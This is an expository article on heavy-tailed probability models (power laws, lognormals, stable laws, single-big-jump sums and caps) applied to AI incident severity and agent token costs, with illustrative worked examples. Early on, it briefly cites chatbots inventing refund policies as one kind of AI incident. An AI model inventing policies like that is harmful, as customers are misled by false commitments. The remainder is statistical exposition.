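# Heavy-tailed models of AI incident severity and task costs, and the effect of finite caps

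## What is a heavy-tailed distribution?

The severity of an AI incident is the amount of harm it does, measured in money, people affected or another stated unit. The cost of an AI task is the money, time or tokens spent on it, including failed attempts. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually bill by them. Both severity and cost can vary enormously from case to case, and a few cases may make up much of the total. Heavy-tailed distributions are the standard mathematical models of such quantities. In these distributions, very large values are rare, but much less rare than they are for something like human height.

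An insurer with records of old incidents, or a company with a log of last month's tasks, might want to forecast its next total by multiplying the average past case by the number of cases it expects. This works very well for some quantities. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest and shortest adult men on record differ in height by a factor of only 4.8, so no single person can move the average height of a crowd by much. American cities and towns, by contrast, differ in population by a factor of at least 150,000. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) report in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* that the average one had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census. That figure is correct but of little use for most purposes, because a large share of the population lives in cities orders of magnitude bigger.

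Some evidence suggests that AI incident severity and task costs are distributed more like city sizes than like human heights. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report written partly by insurers, argue that the upper bound of incident severity appears to be rising, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight language models attempt 500 software problems four times each. Runs on the same problem differed by up to a factor of 30 in tokens, though the most expensive of the four runs cost on average only about twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026), which forecasts the token use of AI agents, cites the same factor of 30 as a reason why users struggle to plan their spending. But a rising worst case and a wide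 spread are compatible with many different tails, and the forecast depends heavily on which tail is assumed.

### The survival function, the tail index and moments

The survival function of a quantity $X$ is the probability $P(X > x)$ that $X$ exceeds a value $x$. If $X$ is severity and $x$ is ten million dollars, it is the share of incidents that do more than that much harm. The function falls towards zero as $x$ grows, and its behaviour at large $x$ is called the "tail" of the distribution.

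"Heavy" needs a point of comparison, and the usual one is the exponential distribution, whose survival function is $e^{-\lambda x}$ for some rate $\lambda$. Each fixed step in $x$ multiplies the remaining probability by the same factor, so large values die out quickly. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential: for any $\mu > 0$, however small, the ratio

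$$\frac{P(X > x)}{e^{-\mu x}}$$

has no upper bound as $x$ grows. A distribution that fails this test is light-tailed. They also warn that the term has no single meaning in practice. Some researchers use it for one particular distribution, others for any distribution with infinite variance.

A power-law tail is one kind of heavy tail. In it, $P(X > x)$ falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes for a heavier tail. Doubling $x$ multiplies the probability by $2^{-\alpha}$, whether $x$ is a thousand or a billion. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, which follows the power law exactly from a minimum value $x_m$ upwards:

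$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_m}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad x \ge x_m.$$

(Conventions differ here, and the difference is easy to miss. Newman, alone and with Clauset and Shalizi, uses $\alpha$ for the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one. An exponent of 2.5 in their papers is a tail index of 1.5. A reader who takes the 2.5 for a tail index will conclude that the variance is finite when it is infinite.)

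The tail index determines which averages exist. The $k$-th moment of $X$ is the expected value of $X^k$: the first moment is the mean, and the variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean. For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, the density is $\alpha x^{-\alpha-1}$, so

$$E[X^k] = \int_1^\infty x^k \, \alpha x^{-\alpha-1} \, dx = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - k} \quad \text{if } k < \alpha,$$

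and the integral diverges otherwise. The $k$-th moment is therefore finite only if $k$ is below $\alpha$. With a tail index of 2 or less the variance is infinite, and with a tail index of 1 or less so is the mean.

### An example with tail index 1.5

One example is a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and $\alpha = 1.5$, so that $P(X > x) = x^{-1.5}$. The unit could be a thousand dollars of harm or a hundred thousand tokens. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from AI data. Newman plots a histogram of a million random numbers drawn from the same distribution to show what a power law looks like.

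The median is the value at which $x^{-1.5} = 0.5$, which is $2^{2/3}$, or about 1.59. The mean is $1.5/(1.5 - 1) = 3$, almost twice the median, and only about 19% of cases exceed it. The variance is infinite because the second moment grows without bound as larger values are included. Values between 1 and a limit $L$ contribute $3(\sqrt{L} - 1)$ to it, which is 27 for a limit of 100, 297 for a limit of 10,000 and 2,997 for a limit of a million.

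The largest 1% of cases also make up about 21.5% of the total. These cases start at a value of about 21.5. In this distribution, the average of all cases above any threshold is three times the threshold, so the top 1% average about 65, compared with 3 for all cases.

Suppose that someone has a record of 100 past cases and wants to budget for the next 100. One case in a thousand exceeds 100, and such cases account for a tenth of the mean. About nine records in ten contain none of them, and the averages of those records centre on 2.7 instead of 3. In the remaining tenth, a single case above 100 has an expected size of 300 and can roughly double the record's average. So a budget based on the record's average will usually be slightly too low, measured against the true mean of 3, and occasionally far too high. The next 100 cases also have about a one-in-ten chance of including a case above 100,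 and a budget based on a typical record would then fall far short. A longer record helps, because the mean is finite and the average eventually converges to it, but it converges more slowly than the textbook rule for averages implies.

### Four tails with the same median

Clauset and colleagues list the stretched exponential, the lognormal and the plain exponential among the common alternatives to a power law. A stretched exponential has a survival function of the form $e^{-\lambda x^{\beta}}$ with $\beta$ below 1, which is a Weibull distribution with shape parameter below 1. A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed.

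All four distributions in the table have the same median as the Pareto example, 1.59. The stretched exponential has $\beta = 0.5$, and the logarithm of the lognormal variable has a standard deviation of 1.5. Both of these parameter values are arbitrary, and different ones would change the numbers in the table considerably.

| Tail | Chance of exceeding 10 medians | 100 medians | 1,000 medians | Mean | Standard deviation | Share of total in top 1% |
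|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in $10^{30}$ | 1 in $10^{301}$ | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.6% |
| Stretched exponential | 1 in 9 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 3.3 billion | 6.6 | 14.8 | 16.2% |
| Lognormal | 1 in 16 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 485,000 | 4.9 | 14.2 | 20.4% |
| Power law (α = 1.5) | 1 in 63 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 3.0 | infinite | 21.5% |

Under the exponential, a case 100 times the median is effectively impossible. Of the other three distributions, the power law has the smallest mean, and it gives a lower probability than the lognormal or the stretched exponential at both 10 and 100 times the median. It overtakes them only at much larger sizes. At 1,000 times the median, a case is nearly eight times as likely under the power law as under the lognormal.

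This makes the lognormal and the power law hard to tell apart. The steepness of the lognormal's survival function at each point can be expressed as a local tail index, which for the lognormal in the table is about 1.3 at 10 medians, 2.2 at 100 and 3.2 at 1,000. Someone whose data thinned out soon after 10 medians could easily report a power law with infinite variance, even though the lognormal has finite moments of every order. The top 1% share doesn't help much either, since 20.4% and 21.5% are too close to separate with a modest sample. Newman gives real examples of data that could be mistaken for a power law. Sightings of North American bird species span more than five orders of magnitude but are probably lognormal, and the sizes of people's email address books seem to follow a stretched exponential. Distinguishing the families takes formal fitting methods and usually a lot of data.

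### Heavy-tailed, infinite variance and infinite mean

These are three different claims, and writers on risk sometimes conflate them. Infinite variance and the 80/20 pattern hold only for certain subclasses of heavy-tailed distributions, as Nair and colleagues stress. Lognormal and stretched exponential distributions are heavy-tailed but have finite moments of every order, whereas with a power-law tail every moment of order above the tail index is infinite (*Free subexponentiality* (2010) compares the two cases). In operational risk, meaning banks' losses from failed processes, systems and people, the "sub-exponential" family of severity models defined in *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) likewise includes both the stretched exponential and models with an infinite mean.

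A heavy tail doesn't guarantee that a few cases dominate the total. If the logarithm of a lognormal quantity has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the top 1% of cases hold only about 3.4% of the total, less than in an exponential distribution. The lognormal still counts as heavy-tailed because the definition concerns only the limit of very large $x$, not the range of values anyone will observe.

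For the forecaster the three claims have quite different consequences:

- If the variance is finite, the usual standard error (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases) is available, though it may be uncomfortably large. With 100 cases it is about 10% of the mean for the exponential in the table and 29% for the lognormal.
- If the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, there is a true mean to aim at, but no finite standard deviation to put into the formula. The Pareto example is of this kind. So are US city populations, for which Newman's fitted exponent corresponds to a tail index of 1.30.
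- If the mean is infinite, there is nothing for the average to converge to. Every actual sample still has a finite average, but Newman explains that this average can vary enormously from one repetition to the next and is no reliable guide to what another sample will contain. His fit for the intensity of solar flares corresponds to a tail index of 0.83, which falls in this class.

Papers on AI risk start from distributions with different tails. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes catastrophic risk modelling as the study of heavy-tailed distributions in which rare extremes dominate the aggregate. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the exponential, which is light-tailed, as a simplest case. In the table, switching from an exponential to a power law raises the probability of an incident 100 times the median by a factor of more than $10^{26}$.

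Bai and colleagues describe token usage as heavy-tailed. They may well be right, but the factor of 30 between runs is weak evidence for it. The largest of four independent draws from an exponential distribution is more than 30 times the smallest about 21% of the time, mostly because the smallest can be close to zero. The ratio depends as much on the smallest value as on the largest, and only the large values are evidence about the tail.

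### Distributions with an upper limit

The strict definition excludes any quantity with a maximum. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) states that every distribution with bounded support, meaning one whose values cannot exceed some fixed number, is light-tailed. The number of people an incident can harm is limited by the number who exist, and the number of tokens an agent can use is limited if the agent has a token cap. Both quantities then have a finite mean and variance, whatever shape the distribution has below the cap. A power law can still be the right description of values below the cap, and how much the cap matters depends on how often cases come near it.

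A cap can censor or truncate data. Censoring records every value above the cap as the cap itself, so with a cap of 100, a case that would have reached 250 appears as 100. Truncation removes values above the cap from the distribution, so that case does not appear, and the probabilities of the remaining values are scaled up to sum to one.

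## When does a sum of random quantities have a power-law tail?

An insurer usually cares about its total losses over a year, and a company about its total bill for a month. The tail of the total depends on the tail of the individual cases, how many there are and whether they are independent. Two common rules about sums are not quite right, and both leave out the tail, which contains the worst years. Introductory statistics courses teach that sums become normal, and writers on heavy tails often reply that infinite variance prevents this.

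### The central limit theorem and stable distributions

Let $S_n = X_1 + \dots + X_n$ be the sum of $n$ independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and finite variance $\sigma^2$. According to the classical central limit theorem, the distribution of

$$\frac{S_n - n\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

approaches the standard normal distribution as $n$ grows. The exponential distribution in the table of four tails, for example, has a mean and a standard deviation of about 2.3. The total of 100 such cases is about 230, with a standard deviation of 23, and about 95% of totals lie between 185 and 275. Nothing about the individual distribution matters in the limit except its mean and variance.

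If the variance is infinite, there is no finite $\sigma$ to divide by, but a different scaling may still produce a limit. The possible limits are the stable distributions. The distribution of $X$ is stable if, for every $n$, the sum of $n$ independent copies of $X$ has the same distribution as $a_n X + b_n$ for some constants $a_n > 0$ and $b_n$, so adding copies changes the scale and location but not the shape. The scaling constant is $a_n = n^{1/\alpha}$ for some $0 < \alpha \le 2$, and $\alpha = 2$ gives the normal distribution. *Stable distributions* (Janson, 2011) collects the explicit formulas, mostly from the second volume of Feller's *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*.

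*On some random walk problems* (2018) notes that the normal is the only stable distribution with finite variance. All the others have power-law tails, and their tail index equals their stability index, so both are written $\alpha$. Paul Lévy characterised the class in the 1920s. Practitioners made little use of it for a long time because only the normal, Cauchy and Lévy distributions have known closed-form densities (Nolan, *Stable Distributions*, 2018). Computer programs now calculate the other densities.

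The generalised central limit theorem specifies which distributions lead to which stable limit. For $\alpha$ below 2 it has two conditions. The tail must vary regularly, which means that

$$P(|X| > x) = x^{-\alpha} L(x)$$

for some slowly varying function $L$. A function varies slowly if $L(cx)/L(x)$ tends to 1 for every fixed $c > 0$, as it does for a constant or a logarithm. The two sides of the distribution must also be in balance: as $x$ grows, the share of the tail probability that belongs to positive values must settle at some limit. Harm and cost can't be negative, so for them this share is always 1 and the balance condition holds automatically.

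If both conditions hold with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, and $L$ tends to a positive constant, then

$$\frac{S_n - n\mu}{n^{1/\alpha}} \to Y,$$

where $Y$ has a stable distribution with the same index $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ below 1 there is no mean to subtract, and $S_n / n^{1/\alpha}$ converges by itself. At $\alpha = 1$ the sum needs a correction of order $n \log n$ before it settles. A non-constant $L$ changes the scaling slightly. Janson gives the conditions as necessary as well as sufficient, so no other distribution has sums that approach a stable law with $\alpha$ below 2, whatever the choice of scaling.

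Lévy published the first complete proof in 1937. Later authors often cite the monograph by Boris Gnedenko and Andrey Kolmogorov instead. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Conditionally Heteroscedastic Models* (2012) traces the power-law case to Theorem 5 in § 35 of that monograph. Nolan treats the theorem in Sections 1.8 and 3.13 of his book. *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) gives a version from a book by Uchaikin and Zolotarev, with the scaling constants written out.

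For the earlier Pareto example, with $\alpha = 1.5$ and a mean of 3, the theorem implies that the total of $n$ cases is roughly $3n + n^{2/3} Y$, where $Y$ has mean zero but is far from symmetric. Its right tail falls as $y^{-1.5}$, and it is positive with probability $1 - 1/\alpha$, which is one third here. About two totals in three are therefore below the expected total, and the rest include large overshoots that balance the shortfalls. At $\alpha = 1.1$, about ten totals in eleven are below it. Several years of comfortably staying within a budget are therefore weak evidence that the budget is large enough on average.

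### How slowly a sample mean converges

Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the error of the sample mean, which is roughly $n^{1/\alpha - 1} Y$. Its standard deviation is infinite for $\alpha$ below 2, so we have to measure its size with something like the median absolute error. Halving the error takes $2^{\alpha/(\alpha - 1)}$ times as much data. With finite variance, the error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes 4 times as much.

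| Tail of the individual cases | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | $n^{-0.50}$ | 4 times | 100 times |
| α = 1.8 | $n^{-0.44}$ | 4.8 times | 178 times |
| α = 1.5 | $n^{-0.33}$ | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| α = 1.3 | $n^{-0.23}$ | 20 times | about 21,500 times |
| α = 1.1 | $n^{-0.09}$ | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |

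The row for 1.3 corresponds to Newman's fit for US city populations. At 1.1, someone with 100 records would need about 200,000 to halve the error, so for most purposes the mean is unusable even though it is finite. The number of records needed rises so steeply as the exponent approaches 1 that whether the mean is finite or infinite matters less in practice than the definitions suggest.

These factors are easy to miss when planning how much data to collect. Any pilot sample has a finite standard deviation, and a planner who uses it in the square-root rule will collect four times the data in every row. But the sample standard deviation tends to grow with the sample size. With $\alpha = 1.5$ it grows as $n^{1/6}$, so it roughly doubles between 100 and 10,000 cases, and the error ends up larger than planned.

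### Infinite variance with a normal limit

Infinite variance does not always produce a power-law limit, though people often shorten the theorem to say that it does. An exception occurs at the boundary, $\alpha = 2$. Suppose that $P(X > x) = x^{-2}$ for $x$ above 1. The variance is infinite because values up to $x$ contribute $2 \ln x$ to the second moment, which grows without bound. But the growth is very slow. Values up to 100 contribute 9.2, and values up to a million contribute 27.6. For the Pareto with $\alpha = 1.5$, the corresponding figures were 27 and 2,997.

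Growth this slow isn't enough to prevent a normal limit. Janson works through the case and finds that

$$\frac{S_n - n\mu}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

approaches a normal distribution. The only trace of the infinite variance is the extra factor $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is 2.1 for a hundred terms and 3.7 for a million. Halving the error of a sample mean takes somewhat more than 4 times the data, about 5.5 times starting from 100 cases. The approach to the normal is also slow, since the corrections shrink only with the logarithm of $n$.

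*Fluctuations of observables in dynamical systems* (2012) divides variables with finite mean into three mutually exclusive cases: the variance is finite, the tail falls as $x^{-2}$ times a slowly varying function and the second moment diverges slowly, or the tail index lies strictly between 1 and 2. The rescaled sum has a non-normal limit only if the index is strictly below 2.

A variable can also have infinite variance and fit none of these cases. Suppose that losses come only in powers of two, as they might if a regulator set fines in doubling tiers, and that a loss is at least $2^k$ with probability $2^{-1.5k}$. The tail follows a power law with index 1.5 on average, but it falls in steps. Raising the threshold by 50% sometimes leaves the probability unchanged and sometimes cuts it by about 65%, however large the threshold is. The tail is therefore not regularly varying, so no choice of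 constants makes the sums converge to a stable law. The sums still vary about as much as in the Pareto case, but their distribution never settles into a single shape, because the shape depends on where $n$ falls relative to the steps.

### The tail of a finite sum

The limit theorems describe the bulk of the distribution of $S_n$, where most totals fall, but give little information about totals far outside it. A sum can look normal in the bulk and still have a power-law tail. For this reason, *Condensation for random variables conditioned by the value of their sum* (2018) analyses the bulk and the tails separately.

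Two simple bounds show why. Let the terms be non-negative, independent and Pareto with any index $\alpha$. The total exceeds $x$ whenever the largest term does, and for large $x$ this happens with probability close to $n P(X > x) = n x^{-\alpha}$. In the other direction, the total can exceed $x$ only if at least one term exceeds $x/n$, which has probability at most

$$n P(X > x/n) = n^{1+\alpha} x^{-\alpha}.$$

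Both bounds fall as $x^{-\alpha}$, so the total has the same tail index as the individual cases. This holds for $\alpha = 1.5$ and also for $\alpha = 3$ or $\alpha = 10$, where the variance is finite and the central limit theorem applies.

The upper bound also shows that adding up a fixed number of thin-tailed terms can't create a power law, even if the terms are dependent. If $P(X > x)$ falls exponentially, then so does $n P(X > x/n)$, though at a slower rate. So if the total for 50 incidents has a power-law tail, the individual incidents must be heavy-tailed too.

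Far enough out, the lower bound is almost exact:

$$P(S_n > x) \approx n P(X > x).$$

*Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) derives where "far enough out" begins for many kinds of tail. The paper centres the terms on their mean, so $x$ is measured from the expected total. For a power law with finite variance, the formula applies once $x$ is a little more than $\sqrt{(\alpha - 2) \ln n}$ standard deviations of the total. With $\alpha = 3$, that is about 2.1 standard deviations for 100 terms, 3.0 for 10,000 and 3.7 for a million. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the theorem concerns the limit of large $n$, but they indicate how slowly the normal region widens.

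Beyond that point, the normal approximation can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The total of 100 Pareto cases with $\alpha = 3$ has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 8.7. The normal approximation gives a chance of about 1 in $10^{23}$ that the total exceeds its mean by ten standard deviations, while the formula for large sums gives about 1 in 6,800.

The lognormal and the stretched exponential also follow the formula eventually, but the boundary lies much further out. For a sum of 10,000 terms, the excess has to be large compared with about 9 standard deviations of the total if the terms are lognormal, and compared with 100 standard deviations if they are stretched exponential with $\beta = 0.5$. Between the normal region and this boundary, neither approximation is guaranteed to be accurate. The lognormal and the power law can therefore imply quite different odds of a disastrous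 total, even though they are hard to tell apart in data on single cases.

### Why one term dominates a large total

The formula has a factor of $n$ because one very large term makes the sum large, and any of the $n$ terms could be that term. Denisov and colleagues give the same explanation.

The sum of two independent draws from the Pareto with $\alpha = 1.5$ can exceed 1,000 because one draw is very large or because both are fairly large. The probability that at least one exceeds 1,000 is about 1 in 15,800, while the probability that both exceed 500 is $500^{-3}$, or 1 in 125 million. A total above 1,000 is therefore almost certainly one huge case and one ordinary one. Splitting the excess between two cases requires two rare events, and under a power law, halving the size each case must reach raises its probability far too little to make up for needing the second one.

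With exponential terms, the density of a pair $(x_1, x_2)$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda(x_1 + x_2)}$. It depends only on the sum, so every way of dividing a given total is equally likely. For tails thinner than the exponential, an even division is the most likely. If two men's heights add up to four metres, each man is probably about two metres tall. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) contrasts sums dominated by one large variable with sums made up of two equal contributions. It also notes that mathematicians haven't agreed on an exact definition of the "principle of a single big jump", and shows that a single term can dominate in some cases that aren't heavy-tailed.

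The principle is usually stated for subexponential distributions, for which $P(X_1 + X_2 > x)$ is asymptotically equal to $2P(X > x)$ as $x$ grows. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) summarises this property by saying that the sum is large with about the same probability as its largest term. All three heavy-tailed distributions in the table of four tails are subexponential. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary's *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* is the standard textbook on the class. Nair and colleagues cover the same material under the name "catastrophe principle".

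The results above concern unusually large totals. In an ordinary total of 100 Pareto cases with $\alpha = 1.5$, the largest case is typically about 28, or roughly a tenth of the total, and its share shrinks as the number of cases $n$ grows. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the share doesn't shrink to zero, because the largest case and the total both grow as $n^{1/\alpha}$. A single case can then make up a large part of even a typical total.

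The formula also gives quick estimates of bad outcomes. The total for the 100 Pareto cases has about a 1% chance of exceeding its mean by more than $y$ when $100\,y^{-1.5} = 0.01$, which gives $y \approx 464$. The mean is 300, so one total in a hundred exceeds about 760, or two and a half times the mean. For 100 exponential cases, the corresponding level is only about 1.25 times the mean.

### A random number of incidents

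The number of incidents in a year is itself random. Actuaries often assume that it follows a Poisson distribution, which is the distribution of the number of events when they occur independently and at a constant average rate. Let $N$ be the number of incidents, independent of their sizes. Averaging the formula over the possible values of $N$ gives

$$P(S_N > x) = \sum_n P(N = n)\,P(S_n > x) \approx \sum_n P(N = n)\; n P(X > x) = E[N]\,P(X > x).$$

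The middle step needs justification because the approximation for $S_n$ gets worse as $n$ grows and the sum runs over all $n$. By Kesten's inequality, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a constant $K$ such that $P(S_n > x)$ is at most $K(1 + \varepsilon)^n P(X > x)$ for every $n$ and $x$. The Poisson probabilities fall fast enough to keep the average of $(1 + \varepsilon)^N$ finite, so very large values of $n$ contribute almost nothing. Embrechts, Klüppelberg and Mikosch give the inequality as Lemma 1.3.5 of *Modelling Extremal Events* and survey results on large sums in Section 8.6.

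Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an insurer expects 20 incidents a year, each with a Pareto-distributed loss with $\alpha = 1.5$ and a minimum of $1,000. The expected yearly loss is $60,000. The chance that the yearly loss exceeds $1 million is about $20 \times 1000^{-1.5}$, or 1 in 1,580. The true figure is closer to 1 in 1,450, because the other incidents add about $60,000, so the largest loss only has to reach about $940,000.

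The formula depends on the number of incidents only through its mean. Doubling that mean doubles the chance of an extreme year, while with $\alpha = 1.5$, doubling the size of every loss multiplies the chance by $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8. When $\alpha$ is above 1, an insurer worried about extreme years should therefore care more about a given proportional rise in severity than about the same rise in frequency.

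Incidents needn't all have the same severity distribution. *The principle of a single big jump* states that if independent terms have tails that are different multiples $c_i$ of the same subexponential tail, the tail of their sum is approximately $\sum c_i$ times that tail at large values. If 90 systems have a multiple of 1 and ten others have a multiple of 50, the ten account for 500/590 of the chance of an extreme total, or about 85%. The other 90 could produce most of the incidents in an ordinary year and still account for only about 15% of that chance.

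If the number of terms $N$ has a power-law tail, the total has one too, even when every term is thin-tailed or constant, which cannot happen with a fixed number of such terms. The tail of $N$ matters more for AI task costs, where the number of steps an agent takes can vary widely, than for incident totals modeled with a Poisson count, which has a thin tail.

### Dependence between terms

Most of these results assume that the terms are independent. The classical central limit theorem still holds under weak dependence, where terms far apart in the sequence are nearly independent, but the variance in the formula changes. Stable limits can also hold under weak dependence, given suitable conditions. Dependence is a bigger problem when the terms share a common cause.

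Suppose 100 customers run their agents on the same AI model, and a fault in the model does the same amount of harm $X$ to each. The total is $100X$, and it exceeds $x$ with probability $P(X > x/100) = 100^{\alpha} x^{-\alpha}$. If the harms were independent with the same distribution, the probability would be about $100\,x^{-\alpha}$. The common fault thus makes an extreme total 10 times as likely at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 10,000 times as likely at $\alpha = 3$. The tail index is the same in both cases, so dependence changes only the multiplier. At $\alpha = 1$ the two probabilities are about equal, and below 1 an extreme total is more likely with independent harms, because each one is another chance of a huge loss.

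No single customer dominates the total in that example, so the single-jump principle fails. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how dependent the terms can be before the principle fails, when they are independent once some common factor is known. The principle still holds under some forms of dependence. In an intermediate example, one big jump causes a positive fraction of the large sums but not all of them.

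A common factor can also keep a heavy tail from showing in any single year's data. Suppose harms within a year are independent and exponential, but their average size varies between years with a power-law tail of index 1.5. Each year's data then look thin-tailed, although each harm has a power-law tail across years. A terrible year consists of many fairly large incidents instead of one giant one. If the exponential distribution's rate parameter varies between years according to a gamma distribution, a common choice, the total of 100 harms in a year is about 7.5 times as likely to be extreme as it would be if the harms were independent with the same overall distribution.

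When losses are dependent, estimates also improve more slowly as records accumulate. For example, if every fault causes the same loss to ten customers, 1,000 customer records contain only 100 independent losses, and their average is no more accurate than the average of those 100.

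## What does a finite cap do to a heavy tail?

A finite cap rules out stable limits with an index below 2, because those limits require infinite variance and a capped quantity has finite variance. If a cap $K$ censors a non-negative quantity $X$, each case counts as $\min(X, K)$. The $k$-th moment of the capped quantity can't exceed $K^k$, so all its moments are finite, however heavy the original tail. The classical central limit theorem then applies, and the total of independent capped cases becomes normal if there are enough of them. Mantegna and Stanley, in *Modeling of Financial Data*, say about ten cases are enough for ordinary distributions. A heavy tail with a high cap can require millions.

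### The crossover number

Let $p = P(X > K)$ be the chance that a single case reaches the cap. Among $n$ cases, $np$ reach it on average. The crossover number is roughly the $n$ at which this average equals 1:

$$n^* = \frac{1}{P(X > K)}.$$

For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, $n^* = K^{\alpha}$.

When $n$ is far below $n^*$, the cap rarely changes the total. It does so only if at least one case exceeds the cap, which has probability at most $np$. If $np$ is 0.001, the capped and uncapped totals are identical at least 99.9% of the time. So if the uncapped total approximately follows a stable distribution, the capped total does too.

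When $n$ is far above $n^*$, many cases reach the cap and no single case affects the total much. For $\alpha$ below 2 and a high cap, the variance of one capped case is about $\frac{2}{2-\alpha} K^2 p$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, this makes the standard deviation of the total about $2K\sqrt{np}$. At $np = 100$, the largest possible case is a twentieth of a standard deviation. At $np = 0.0001$, it is about 50 standard deviations, so one case can dominate the total.

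The change around $n^*$ is gradual. The chance that no case has reached the cap is about 37% at $n^*$ and 5% at three times $n^*$.

### An example with a cap of 10,000

The moments of a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, censored at $K$, follow from integrating the survival function up to the cap:

$$E[\min(X,K)^k] = 1 + \int_1^K k x^{k-1} x^{-\alpha}\,dx = \frac{k K^{k-\alpha} - \alpha}{k - \alpha}, \qquad k \neq \alpha.$$

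In the running example with $\alpha = 1.5$, a cap of $K$ gives a mean of $3 - 2/\sqrt{K}$ and a second moment of $4\sqrt{K} - 3$. With a cap of 10,000, the mean is 2.98, compared with 3 without a cap, and the second moment is 397 instead of infinite. The standard deviation is 19.7. One case in a million reaches the cap, so the crossover number is one million.

Only one case in a million exceeds the cap, but under censoring these cases contribute $K^2 p = 100$ to the second moment of 397. Truncation would remove them, lowering the second moment to 297 and the variance by about a quarter.

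Skewness, the third central moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation, is a convenient measure of how far a total is from normal. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential. A single capped case has a skewness of about 260. The total of $n$ independent cases has a skewness of about $260/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to 0.5 takes about 270,000 cases.

| Number of cases | Average number at the cap | Skewness of the total | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
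|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 26 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 6.6% |
| 270,000 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.66% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 0.026 | 0.066% |

The standard deviations in the last column are correct at every sample size, but for small samples they are a poor guide to the range of likely totals. The total of 100 cases has a mean of 298 and a standard deviation of 197. A normal distribution with those parameters puts about 16% of totals below 100, but no total can be that low because each case is at least 1. It also puts the total exceeded once in a thousand samples at about 910, while the approximation for one large case puts it at about 2,450.

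A sample of 100 records wouldn't reveal the standard deviation of 19.7 either. Its own standard deviation is typically between 3 and 4, because most of the variance comes from cases too rare to appear in it. Well below the crossover number, the typical error of the sample mean falls roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, as it would without a cap. It falls as $n^{-1/2}$ only above that number.

### When the cap determines the mean

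In the last example, raising the cap from 10,000 to 100 million only moves the mean from 2.98 to 2.9998. The cap has a much larger effect if the tail index is below 1. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the uncapped mean is infinite and the capped mean is $5K^{0.2} - 4$, which is about 27.5 for a cap of 10,000 and 195 for a cap of 100 million. Every doubling of a high cap adds about 15% to the mean.

A forecaster in this position needs to know the cap even if no past case has come near it. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the average of 100 cases is typically about 15 under either cap, which is roughly half the true mean under the lower cap and a thirteenth of it under the higher one. The forecaster usually can't tell from 100 cases which cap applies. Either cap makes the mean finite, but a forecaster who is unsure of the cap is also unsure of the mean.

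The next table compares four tail indices under the same cap of 10,000.

| Tail index | Mean without a cap | Mean with the cap | Crossover number | Cases needed for a skewness of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | infinite | 27.5 | 1,585 | 2,550 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.2 | 63,000 | 46,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.98 | 1 million | 270,000 |
| 1.8 | 2.25 | 2.249 | 16 million | 840,000 |

The heaviest tail has the smallest crossover number because a heavier tail reaches a given cap in fewer cases, so the cap affects totals sooner. The crossover number therefore measures how relevant the cap is and shouldn't be read as a measure of how heavy the tail is. The last two columns also differ more as $\alpha$ approaches 2. At $\alpha = 1.8$, totals are only moderately skewed long before cases start to reach the cap, because the uncapped variance only just diverges. When $\alpha$ is above 2, the variance is finite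 and sums become normal with or without a cap.

### Truncated Lévy flights

Physicists studied the same problem in financial markets, where price changes looked like draws from a stable distribution but couldn't plausibly have infinite variance. Schinckus (2013) reviews the techniques they developed. In 1994 Mantegna and Stanley introduced the truncated Lévy flight, a random walk whose steps come from a symmetric stable distribution with all values beyond a cutoff $\pm\ell$ removed rather than censored.

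Their test for convergence uses the probability density of the sum at zero, the "probability of return to the origin". This is the part of the distribution that a shortage of data affects least. For a stable distribution the density at zero falls as $n^{-1/\alpha}$. For a normal distribution it falls as $1/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one step. Mantegna and Stanley locate the crossover where the two formulas give the same value, which requires

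$$n^{1/\alpha - 1/2} \propto \sigma.$$

The truncated standard deviation grows as $\ell^{(2-\alpha)/2}$, and solving for $n$ gives $n_\times \approx A\,\ell^{\alpha}$, where $A$ depends only on $\alpha$. They give this result for $\alpha$ from 1 up to 2. The probability $p$ of a step beyond $\ell$ falls as $\ell^{-\alpha}$, so this is the rule $np = 1$ again, up to a constant.

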